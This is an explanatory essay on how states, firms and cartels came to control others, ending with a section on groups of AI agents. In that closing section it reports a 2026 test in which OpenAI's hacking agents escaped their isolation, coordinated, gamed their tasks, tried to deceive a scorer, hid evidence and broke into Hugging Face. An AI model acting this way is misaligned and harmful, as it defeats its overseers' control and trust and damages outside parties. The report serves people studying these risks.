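In 1985, the sociologist Charles Tilly similarly compared European governments to protection rackets. Rulers fought rivals abroad and crushed rivals at home. To pay for this, they taxed people, set up offices to collect the taxes, and protected those who paid. Tilly didn't think these rulers meant to create national states. Most of their governments did not last. By his count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

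In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed that states formed where defeated people could not move away. In the Amazon, he argued, the losers could always clear more forest elsewhere, so villages fought often but seldom ruled one another. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, desert, mountains and sea left the losers nowhere else to farm, so they stayed and paid tribute, and the winners became a ruling class. Carneiro called this confinement "circumscription". Dense neighbouring populations can also prevent people from leaving. The theory fits the valleys of the Nile and of the Tigris and Euphrates, but any theory of state origins would have to fit them, because they are home to some of the best-known early states.

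In these accounts, groups seek control because it brings income. Models in which groups merely cooperate well lack this motive. But badly organized gangs have it too, so cooperation matters here mainly because it determines which gangs succeed.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

These ideas are hard to test on the first states because nobody kept statistics before states existed. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) instead studied the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government lost control of large areas in the 1990s and armed groups moved in.

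Some of these groups came to look a lot like governments. One of them, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It took a census in each village to collect a poll tax, sold mining permits and held monopolies on beer, liquor and cigarettes. It set its tax on business turnover at 10 percent to compete with the Congolese state's rate. It also had a legal system, a logo and an anthem.

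To find out what makes armed groups settle, Sánchez de la Sierra used two sudden changes in mineral prices, over which armed groups in Congo had little influence. In 2000, Sony announced a Christmas release for the PlayStation 2, which used coltan. Speculation drove the daily price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for safe investments.

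Coltan is easier to tax than gold. A miner digs about 20 kilograms of coltan a day, and porters carry it out in sacks along roads that armed groups can block. A day's gold weighs a few grams and is easy to hide in a pocket. If armed groups settle where they can collect revenue, a higher coltan price should bring them to the mines, and a higher gold price should bring them to the villages where miners spend what they earn.

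A team of surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, reconstructing the history of the village and its mines from 1995 onwards. The survey covered 411 mines. For each year, the surveyors asked whether an armed group held a monopoly of violence, whether it collected taxes and whether it protected people. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the chance of each outcome when the world price doubles.

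| | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly of violence at the mine | +5 | No clear effect |
| Customs tax at the mine | +4 | No clear effect |
| Protection at the mine | +4 | No clear effect |
| Monopoly of violence in the village | No clear effect | +8 |
| Protection in the village | No clear effect | +10 |

Olson's theory predicts this pattern. The effect of coltan was also concentrated near airstrips, from which traders could fly the mineral out. When the price of gold rose, armed groups in the villages began taxing food markets and set up offices to collect taxes. When the price of coltan rose, they let such offices lapse because it was easier to collect taxes at a roadblock.

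The effects are modest, though, and the process was violent. The share of coltan municipalities attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold municipalities. The data also depend on what villagers remembered, sometimes more than a decade later, although the surveyors checked the accounts against one another.

Whether people gained depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra built an index of welfare from cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving into a village. The index was higher under militias that had begun as popular self-defence, and under army units running their own rackets, than where no armed group ruled. It was no higher under groups from outside the area. Richer villages may have attracted certain groups, so he also used a peace agreement that made many armed groups withdraw after 2003, and militia rule still looked beneficial.

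Of the groups in the study, the militias most closely resemble a coalition that turns to control. Villagers formed them for defense or revenge, and some grew into regional forces that ruled other people's villages. Households saw the rule of village militias as legitimate in 75 percent of cases, but that of regional militias in only 20 percent. Among members whose ethnicity the survey recorded, 93 percent in village militias shared the village chief's ethnicity, compared with 29 percent in regional militias. Defensive alliances can evidently start to rule outsiders, as the Swiss alliance did. The figures don't show how many village militias became regional forces and how many stayed local or broke up.

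In a follow-up, *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues tested Olson's point about time by studying remote villages where armed groups taxed, administered and protected people until an international military operation made regular taxation impossible. The same groups then came back to plunder. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, take this as a warning that weak governments may expose their citizens to robbery by stopping rebels from taxing them. The groups changed their means when the old ones stopped working, which is a good example of goal-directed behaviour, but each fighter's wish for an income would explain the change as well as a group goal would.

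The Congo studies therefore provide strong evidence that armed groups will control people where doing so is profitable. They provide less evidence on whether competition creates the aim of control, since these groups were armed and looking for revenue from the start.

### War, horses and large states

Large states are a harder test of the idea that competition favours cooperative groups. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates societies in Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. The map is divided into squares 100 kilometres wide, and each farming square starts as an independent community. Communities can acquire institutions that hold large groups together, but these are a burden to maintain and tend to disappear. States with more of these institutions win more wars and sometimes impose them on the people they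 conquer. Mountains help defenders. Military technology, especially the use of horses, spreads from the steppe and makes war more intense.

The simulation explained 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states appeared, but only 16 percent without the spread of military technology. It models multilevel selection at the scale of continents, and it matches history well for such a simple model. But the place where horses first appeared was an input to the model, and much of the model's fit depended on horses. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) presents a more detailed simulation in which states also collapse. To reproduce history, this simulation needed several advances in farming and warfare added at particular places and times. Competition may have operated everywhere, but its results depended on accidents such as where and when these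 advances occurred.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, compared 17 possible causes of social complexity, including irrigation, trade, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. They used Seshat, a databank with information on 373 societies in 35 regions, the earliest from 9600 BC. They measured the size of each society, the number of levels in its hierarchies and the sophistication of its government, then tested which causes in one century best predicted these measures in the next.

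Societies grew larger and more complex where farming was productive and had a long history, and where armies had a wide range of weapons and armour. The strongest predictor was the arrival of iron and cavalry. Explanations based on farming and public services or trade fitted the data much worse than those based on farming and war. The best models explained about 90 percent of the variation, partly because a society that is large in one century tends to be large in the next. When the models excluded this continuity, they explained between 58 and 71 percent.

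The equation for size also bears on whether groups keep growing. If *S* is a society's size now, its expected size a century later is

−0.24 + 1.2*S* − 0.04*S*² + 0.10*A* + 0.00002*L* + 0.16*H*

*A* is the farming yield in tons per hectare, *L* is the number of years since farming began, and *H* is 0 before iron and cavalry and 2 once both have arrived. Each extra unit of size means a society ten times as large. The term with *S*² slows growth as societies get bigger.

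In a region with a yield of 1 ton and 4,000 years of farming, the size of societies settles at about 4.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale without iron and cavalry, and at about 6.1 with both, which makes them roughly 25 times as large. Two-thirds of the rise on this scale comes in the first four centuries, and about nine-tenths is complete after eight.

Turchin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the historical record. Very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry reached a region. The largest empires then stayed at around 3 million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder raised the limit. Farming did not always lead to large states. In 23 percent of the regions where it was common by 500 BC, no state reached 100,000 square kilometres before AD 1500. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* adds that societies have often shrunk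 or become simpler, although growth in complexity has been more common.

### How far to trust the databank

In 2019, several of Seshat's architects used its data in a *Nature* study, which reported that complex societies came before moralizing gods. Critics showed that most of the relevant data were missing and that the researchers had treated the gaps as evidence that such gods were absent. When the critics used only the observed data, the result reversed, and *Nature* retracted the study in 2021. The 2022 study instead filled the gaps many times with plausible values and checked how much the results changed.

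Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, review the field that grew up around this work. Some critics doubt that anyone can measure its key variables consistently over thousands of years. Others object that a pattern across many societies doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. The field is also small. Of the 127 works in the review, Turchin wrote or co-wrote more than a third, and about three in ten use or discuss Seshat, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

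*Rise of the war machines*, a companion study, found that neither the size of states nor the quality of their government did much to drive military technology. Stateless people on the steppe, for example, were the first to fight on horseback. This counts against the possibility that large states develop better weapons, which would make weapons a result of size instead of a cause.

The role of horses is harder to determine. Turchin argues that cavalry made war more dangerous, which favoured societies that cooperated well. But horses also carry messages, officials and supplies, so they might have let a ruler hold more land without any change in how well people cooperated. Turchin and colleagues themselves explain the small area of the Aztec Empire, less than 30,000 square kilometres, by the need to move troops and supplies on foot. The only very large empire in the Americas before Columbus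 was that of the Incas, who had llamas to carry goods. There is good evidence that war and technology made states larger, but much weaker evidence that they did so by selecting for cooperation.

### How often balancing failed

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) found that, over the longer historical record, periods in which one state dominated were about as common as periods with a balance of power. Conquest would seldom get far if weaker states reliably joined forces against the strongest. Political scientists who expect them to do so have drawn mostly on modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. The book collects eight case studies from elsewhere, including ancient China, India, Rome, the Middle East and the Americas before and after Columbus, and concludes that much of the conventional wisdom about balancing fails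 outside Europe.

Sometimes neighbours joined forces and still lost. In 853 BC, about a dozen kings, including Ahab of Israel, fought the Assyrians at Qarqar in Syria and seem to have delayed them for some years. Over the next two centuries, Assyria conquered most of the region. A coalition of Babylonians and Medes finally destroyed the Assyrian capital in 612 BC, too late to save the kingdoms that had already disappeared.

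In China, seven major states competed for more than two centuries until one of them, Qin, finished conquering the other six in 221 BC. Five of its rivals attacked it together in 318 BC and lost. Qin was good at breaking up alliances, for example by bribing ministers and offering one state land at the expense of another. It had also reorganized itself for war by registering its households and giving soldiers higher ranks for the enemies they killed. Its rivals had reasons to cooperate, but each also had a reason to let the others do the fighting or to make a separate deal with Qin.

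Rome is a stranger case because balancing helped it rise. Around 200 BC, several Greek states feared the kings of Macedon and Syria and appealed to Rome for help. Rome defeated both kings and came to dominate the states that had invited it in. Outsiders who help the weaker side can keep a region balanced, as in Levine and Modica's model, but only if they leave afterward.

The eight cases may exaggerate how often balancing fails. Historians know a lot about Assyria, Qin and Rome because those states won. The longer record partly addresses this bias, though it depends on judgments about which states belonged to the same system and which one dominated it.

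*The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review essay on this book and three others, concludes that only a weak form of the theory might survive, in which states feel pressure to balance but a balance doesn't necessarily result. Supporters of the theory still see this pressure today. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, thinks that nobody should be surprised by how other countries have responded to Donald Trump's threats. Such a response is compatible with the historical record, since the Chinese states also responded to Qin.

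### Mountains, plains and small states

Mountains may explain Europe's long division into rival states better than alliances do. The geographer Jared Diamond argued that Europe's mountain barriers and jagged coast kept any one power from taking over, while China's open plains made it easy to unite. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulation in which many small territories fight their neighbours on a detailed map of Eurasia. In the simulation, rough terrain makes conquest harder, and productive farmland gives a state more resources for war.

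In the simulation, terrain alone was enough to produce a united China and a divided Europe. Differences in farmland had the same result without the mountains, because northern China has a large, productive core from which one state could conquer the rest. Since either cause is sufficient, we can't tell from the simulation which mattered more in history. It does weaken the case for balancing, because it produces a divided Europe from geography alone.

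Small states also did better in Europe than Tilly's theory suggests. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), the political scientist Scott Abramson mapped European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that small ones thrived until the end of that period. If war favoured large states, small ones should have disappeared as armies grew and gunpowder spread. Abramson argues that rich towns could pay for walls and soldiers, so a small area with busy trade could defend itself against a much larger kingdom. To check that towns caused small states and not the other way round, he used past variations in climate that affected how many people an area could feed. He found that states were smaller where the climate favoured towns.

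Tilly's figures for 1500 and 1900 are compatible with this, because most of the decline in the number of states came late in that period. Napoleon's wars eliminated hundreds of small German territories, and the unification of Italy and Germany removed most of the small states that remained there. In 1790, the European record still gave little reason to conclude that small states were bound to disappear.

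### One world state or two hundred countries

Carneiro estimated that there were about 600,000 independent political units around three thousand years ago, most of them single villages, and about 150 in the 1970s. He projected that the decline would end in a single world state around 2300.

The date depends on how one extends the curve. If the number fell from 600,000 to 150 in three thousand years, it halved about every 250 years. At that rate, going from 150 to one would take another 1,800 years, so reaching one by 2300 would require the decline to become several times faster. The figure of 600,000 is also a guess, because no one counted villages in 1000 BC.

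The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members, had about 150 when Carneiro published his projection in 1978, and now has 193. Membership is an imperfect count because some old states joined late, as Switzerland did in 2002, but most of the increase comes from new states.

Many of the new states are tiny, so the number of countries might be a poor measure of how divided the world is. But the world has also become more divided by another measure, the chance that two people picked at random live under the same government. That chance was roughly 12 percent in the late 1930s, counting colonies as part of the empires that ruled them. Today it is roughly 7 percent, and most of that comes from China and India, which each have a little over a sixth of the world's population.

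Most of the new states came from the collapse of empires. Seventeen countries joined the United Nations in 1960 alone, nearly all of them former African colonies, and the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states in 1991. There are several explanations for why this happened and why nobody conquered the pieces:

- **Trade.** Small countries do well if they can sell abroad, as in Alesina and Spolaore's model. But trade also flourished before 1914, when European empires were still growing, and the Soviet Union broke up without having been very open to it.
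- **The cost of ruling.** Nationalism, mass politics and cheap rifles made it expensive to govern people who didn't want to be governed. This fits the British, French and Portuguese empires well. It explains less about why small, weak states have survived next to strong ones.
- **Protection by outsiders.** After 1945, the great powers mostly refused to recognize conquests, and nuclear weapons made wars between them too dangerous. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months.

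The difficulty of ruling unwilling people probably explains most of the break-up of empires, and protection by strong states probably explains most of the survival of weaker states. Neither condition is permanent, because cheaper surveillance could make unwilling people easier to rule and strong states could withdraw their protection. Russia has tried since 2022 to annex parts of Ukraine by force, which shows that the rule against conquest depends on states to enforce it.

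The count also misses control without annexation. The countries of Eastern Europe were formally independent during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when their governments pursued policies it opposed. Some of the apparent decline in control is therefore only a change in form. But some of the decline seems real, since most former colonies can now set their own taxes and choose their allies.

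Carneiro could reply that eighty years is a short interruption in a three-thousand-year trend, since large empires such as Rome have broken up before and others have followed. But he would still need a reason to expect the trend to continue, and the causes that he and Tilly gave, war and the lack of anywhere to flee, have produced long plateaus as well as growth.

### When the list has only conquerors on it

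Writers who warn about AI often cite conquerors. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with a small force of Spaniards, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, and the East India Company went from trading in India to governing much of it. These cases show that a small, well-organized group can take over a much larger society, but not how often such groups succeed.

Failed conquests are easy to find. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida and marched about 300 men inland, hoping to repeat what Cortés had done. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. In southern Chile, the Mapuche stopped the Spanish advance and kept their independence for most of the colonial period. Lists of conquerors also tend to omit how their conquests ended. Napoleon dominated Europe for less than a decade, and Alexander's generals divided his empire soon after he died.

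The short versions of these stories also leave out the allies. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. From their point of view, the Tlaxcalans were balancing against the strongest power in the region by joining a newcomer. Like the Greeks who had called in Rome, they ended up with a new ruler.

The warning can still be reasonable even if few attempts succeed, provided there are many attempts and a single success is permanent. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance, fifty attempts have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success. But this argument requires estimates of the success rate, the number of attempts and the chance of undoing a defeat, which a list of victories doesn't provide.

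We also need to study failures to work out why the winners won. Narváez had horses, steel weapons and Spanish soldiers, as Cortés did, but he had no Tlaxcalan allies and found no capital in Florida whose capture would have given him an empire. A reader who knew only about Cortés might attribute his victory to better weapons and planning, and would then expect Narváez to have won too.

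## Evidence from corporations and cartels

The East India Company is the only business among the conquerors on such lists. Millions of other firms have competed for customers, workers and money without governing anyone, and economists have records of the firms that failed as well as those that succeeded. Firms also interest writers on AI, some of whom think a large corporation is already a kind of artificial agent.

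### Are corporations already a kind of AI?

In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that states and corporations are robots that people began building a few hundred years ago, and that they now rule the world. Thomas Hobbes had compared the state to an automaton in 1651. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, Runciman adds that states and corporations outlive people and can carry out enormously complex decisions. He thinks founders get too much credit. Selling books by post was an old idea when Jeff Bezos started Amazon, and Runciman sees the company Bezos built around it as his real achievement.

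Boing Boing (2017) reports that the novelist Charlie Stross calls corporations "slow AIs" that pursue growth above any moral consideration. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, notes that some people who accept the comparison conclude that corporations are dangerous, while others conclude that AI can't be so bad, since corporations have helped to make people much richer.

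In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace questions the argument that AI will probably end in catastrophe by restating it with corporations in place of AI systems. In this version, firms pursue goals because doing so is profitable, and those goals, such as maximizing revenue, differ from what people in general want. Firms can also do things no individual can, so they should gradually gather power until they control the future. Few people expect this to happen. Anyone who answers that firms consist of humans, or that they aren't clever or unified enough, has to add these points to the argument about AI and show that AI is different.

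One answer, from Miles, is that a firm can do a lot of work at once but can't react faster than the slowest person involved, so even governments can sometimes keep up with it. Firms also gain surprisingly little from having many minds. In Miles's toy model, the quality of each person's idea is a random number with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the firm uses the best idea. The best of 100 ideas should then average about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165. Miles gives lower figures, about 125 and 135, but they show the same diminishing returns. In practice, colleagues tend to have similar ideas, and managers may not recognize the best one.

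Firms can't copy themselves. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the descendants of one superb company haven't taken over every market. Branwen answers that firms are made of people, who can't be copied. A firm staffed entirely by AI systems wouldn't have this problem.

A firm also needs the cooperation of its staff. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days after most of the employees threatened to leave. His return complicates Runciman's view that the firing was a sign that a company's internal structure matters as much as the brilliance of the people in it.

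These answers meet Grace's challenge by naming differences between firms and AI, but they also concede her main point that having goals at odds with other people's isn't enough to gain control over them. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects instead that governments are the most powerful human organizations, and that some have built nuclear arsenals or brought disaster on their own people. Governments wouldn't let a firm keep nuclear weapons, and they might restrain any firm that threatened to become a rival. If so, the record of corporations is mostly evidence of how agents behave when something stronger is watching them.

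### Why firms stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy everything they need on the market. He answered that using a market has costs, such as those of finding a supplier and agreeing on a contract. Organizing work inside a firm also has costs, and these rise as managers take on more. A firm should therefore grow until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying someone else to do it.

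Suppose a bicycle maker can buy saddles for 21 each, plus 1 per saddle for dealing with the supplier. Making a saddle costs 20 plus the managers' time. While the firm is small, that time costs 1 per saddle, so making saddles is cheaper, at 21 against 22. Once the managers also oversee the making of chains and tyres, their time costs 3 per saddle. Making a saddle then costs 23, so it is cheaper to buy.

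New technology can make firms larger or smaller. Patel expects AI to make them much larger, because copies of the same system could work together at very little cost. Blockworks' *The Coasean Singularity is nigh* points out that websites and email made it cheaper to deal with outsiders, which helped Apple, Dell and Nike rely on suppliers around the world.

Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's theory, gave one reason for firms to merge and another for them to stay separate. If a supplier builds a factory to serve a single customer, that customer can then dictate terms, so the two may be better off as one firm. But large firms lose information and effort at every level of management. In the invented example below, each manager supervises ten people, and each layer of management loses 10 percent of what the layer below could have produced. A worker who did exactly what the owners wanted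 would produce 100. Each worker costs 60, including a share of the managers' pay.

| Layers of management | Workers | Output per worker | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 300 |
| 2 | 100 | 81 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 72.9 | 12,900 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 65.6 | 56,100 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59.0 | −95,100 |

This firm should stop at 10,000 workers. If each layer lost only 5 percent, it could profitably grow to nine layers and a billion workers, although a real firm would run out of customers long before that. The limit therefore depends heavily on how well orders and information travel.

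Williamson also asked why a large firm couldn't buy small ones and step in only when doing so would help. He answered that head office can't credibly promise to leave them alone the rest of the time. Managers who suspect that head office will take their profits or overrule them have less reason to work hard than they did as owners.

In these theories, coordination costs limit a firm's size even if no rivals join forces against it. The theories also explain how a firm can grow without seeking control, since it may buy a supplier only to save money.

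### Bigger firms, but not the same ones

Karl Marx suspected that industry would become concentrated in fewer hands, and in 1916 Lenin was sure of it, as the Becker Friedman Institute's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023) recalls. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, tested the idea with a century of data on American businesses, and found a persistent rise. It was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Chicago Booth gives some of the figures:

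| Share of US corporate assets | 1930s | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1 percent of firms | 70% | 90% |
| Largest 0.1 percent of firms | 47% | 88% |

This is good evidence that groups can keep growing for a long time, but it doesn't show that one of them is about to dominate the others. The United States has several million corporations, so the top 0.1 percent includes thousands of firms, many of which compete with one another. The top firms' share can also rise without any large firm growing. If the number of tiny firms doubles, about twice as many firms make up the top 1 percent, and their combined share goes up. Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and that these industries also grew faster. That looks more like a result of the advantages of large-scale production than of firms using their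 power to limit output and raise prices.

The same firms may not remain the largest. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group of firms disappeared within roughly ten years, and a firm's chance of disappearing in the next year didn't depend on its age. At that rate, of 1,000 firms, about 31 would remain after fifty years and about one after a century.

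Firms that had lasted for decades were no safer than new ones. This counts against the idea that early winners become unbeatable because each success makes the next more likely, as in the example of the twelve leagues. But Iyengar (2015), in *This is how long your business will last, according to science*, notes that these "deaths" include mergers and acquisitions as well as bankruptcies. A company that is bought counts as dead, though its factories and staff may carry on under the new owner. Some of the deaths therefore helped the survivors grow, much as conquering a province helps an empire grow. So the economy can become more concentrated even if firms are short-lived on average.

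### How cartels end

A cartel is closer than a firm to a coalition as defined here, because its members remain separate and can leave. It also has a simple reason to break up. Suppose *n* firms share a monopoly profit equally in every round. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. If another round follows with probability *d*, loyalty pays only if

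*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The minimum *d* rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.9 with ten, because each member's share shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same. So a cartel becomes harder to hold together as it grows, but competitors it leaves out can undercut it.

Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, distinguished international cartels that competition authorities ended from those that collapsed on their own through cheating, quarrels or the arrival of new competitors. Zhou reports in *Evaluating Leniency* that the 1990s cartels in their sample lasted eight years on average. That is long enough to cost customers a lot of money, but much shorter than the Swiss Confederation has lasted.

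Cartels that retaliated against members they suspected of cheating were more likely to collapse. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of punishment sustains cooperation, and an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. Retaliation may therefore be a sign that a cartel is already failing rather than the cause of its collapse.

Impatience also mattered. A firm that urgently needs money gives less weight to future profits, which has the same effect as a lower *d*. In the international study, changes in the firms' own circumstances affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) studied more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that they were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. Both studies therefore link impatience to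 cartel breakup, but they disagree on whether market interest rates are a good measure of it.

Both studies rely largely on detected cartels. The best-hidden ones may last much longer, and others may fall apart too quickly for anyone to notice. Enforcement also affected the results, since a cartel's chance of ending rose significantly after 1995, when authorities stepped up action against international cartels. We therefore can't treat eight years as the natural lifespan of a price-fixing agreement.

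### The company that ruled India

The English East India Company received a royal charter in 1600 to trade in Asia. In the late 1600s, its director Sir Josiah Child tried to use force in India, and the Mughal Empire routed his troops, as The Victorian Web describes. The last great Mughal emperor, Aurangzeb, died in 1707, and separate governors then took over the provinces.

Macmillan's *From the British East India Company to the British Empire in India* explains that the Company's managers in London did not set out to rule India, because they disliked expense and risk and opposed interference in Indian politics. But when fighting broke out, people from the surrounding countryside took refuge at the Company's fortified trading posts, and the Company gradually came to govern the land around them.

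In 1757 East India Company troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal, with help from one of his own generals and from local bankers. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, most of them Indian, who won it more territory to tax. Conquering states grow through the same feedback. By 1803 the Company had replaced the Mughals as the dominant power in India, according to the Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, a review of William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy*. The Millennium Post's *From a commercial company to the rulers of India* reports that the Company's army was larger than Britain's.

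The Company's private army set it apart from nearly all firms today, but an army alone did not guarantee conquest. Child had troops and cannon, and he lost because the Mughals were still strong. The Dutch East India Company ruled much of Java, but in Japan, where the government was strong, it accepted being confined to a tiny island in Nagasaki harbour so that it could trade. The English Levant Company did business in the Ottoman Empire for more than two centuries and never governed any of it. So weak rivals probably mattered at least as much as the Company's strength.

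Distance also helped the Company, because a letter from London could take six months to arrive, so neither the directors nor Parliament could stop a war before it began. Parliament tightened its control after the Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772. It passed a law to regulate the Company in 1773, set up a government board to supervise it in 1784 and ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. In 1858, after a large rebellion, the British government took over completely and ruled India itself, so Indians remained under foreign rule.

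The Victorian Web also argues that many wealthy and influential Indians wanted the Company's rule. Some profited from it, and many princes kept their thrones under treaties that recognized the Company's supremacy. As with Rome's allies, it is hard to know how many would have agreed if refusing had been safe.

The East India Company's history weakens the reply to Grace that firms are safe because they consist of humans. The Company depended on human officers and soldiers, but this did little to protect the people it ruled, because the officers could get rich from conquest. Robert Clive came home with a huge fortune, and his interests differed from those of the directors, who had to pay for the wars. The Company may therefore have gained control of outsiders without itself aiming at conquest.

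### What the law contributes

Modern firms compete within states that decide what the firms may do. Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* quotes a summary of Runciman's view that compares the state to a general AI and a corporation to a narrow one, limited to the powers the state has given it. Runciman points out that even the most powerful companies have neither an army nor a currency. By his account, the US Treasury stopped Facebook's plan for a currency called Libra after the company announced it. In 1911, American courts split Standard Oil into 34 companies.

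State intervention makes firms a poor test of unsupervised competition. Without it, the largest American firms might have grown even larger. Company rule may be rare today more because states are strong than because competition restrains firms.

But the law also helps firms to grow. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, which makes it easier to raise money from strangers, and courts enforce a firm's contracts long after its founders have died. Legal enforcement matters for cartels too. Germany's highest court ruled in 1897 that cartel agreements were binding, so members could sue a cheat instead of starting a price war. American courts ruled against cartels. In 1898 an appeals court found against six makers of iron pipe who had been fixing prices. The ban on price fixing helped push most of them into a merger soon afterward, which the law still allowed and which bound them more tightly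 than the cartel had.

Firms can also try to influence the states that supervise them. Runciman says much of Silicon Valley makes its money from services that capture government agencies. He also says the investor Peter Thiel understood that the best monopoly is the state's. Many members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company, and in 1773 the Parliament that regulated the Company also approved a £1.4 million loan to rescue it.

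## Evidence from groups of AI agents

Corporations are only a proxy for AI systems, but researchers have also observed groups of AI agents directly for several years. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks on its own. The most detailed record comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

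OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the main source for what the agents did and why.

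### How the group formed

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. It was told that it would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had an impossible task because the flaw they were given could not be used to retrieve the string.

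On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Other agents had set up a different message board about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

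Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not included such a check, so they could have passed by handing in their answers. Instead, they began several large projects to deceive the scorer or hide the evidence, including the attack and the rest of their most ambitious work.

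Nobody appointed a coordinator. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder's budget was running low, so it passed its notes to the newcomer, which the report calls PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE[big] then sent out hundreds of assignments, though these were only about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it, sometimes through several other agents.

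Agents usually named themselves after their tasks, and those with identical tasks sometimes formed teams. Over five days they developed personal mailboxes and words for reserving shared equipment or blocking a plan. The first mailbox stayed empty, but another agent had the same idea five hours later and it spread. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they also developed signatures that proved who had sent a message.

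These rules worked unevenly. In one team, the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding. A teammate waited, announced a countdown and took over the job, and the first agent later returned and thanked it. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Even this group had trouble coordinating, and some agents complained when others overwrote their work.

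Most of the messages did not give orders. Wijk and colleagues sorted them automatically by type. Excluding files and messages that fitted no category, about 53 percent shared information or ideas, 27 percent asked questions or made requests, and only 5 percent dealt with coordination.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds, and the reluctant agent appears to have gone through with the experiment. One early volunteer never reported back, and other agents warned everyone not to try the same thing.

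Volunteering to accept a loss for a shared aim is a sign of a coalition. The agents that volunteered couldn't even expect anything in return, because each agent stopped running once its task ended.

But the loss was often small. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the answer. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of passing, and its experiment has a 10 percent chance of improving the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. By volunteering, it loses an average of 0.05 passes and gives the others an average of 0.3 (0.1 × 300 × 0.01). It should volunteer if it cares about another agent's success at least a sixth as much as its own. An agent with a 50 percent chance of passing would have to care more about another agent's success than its own.

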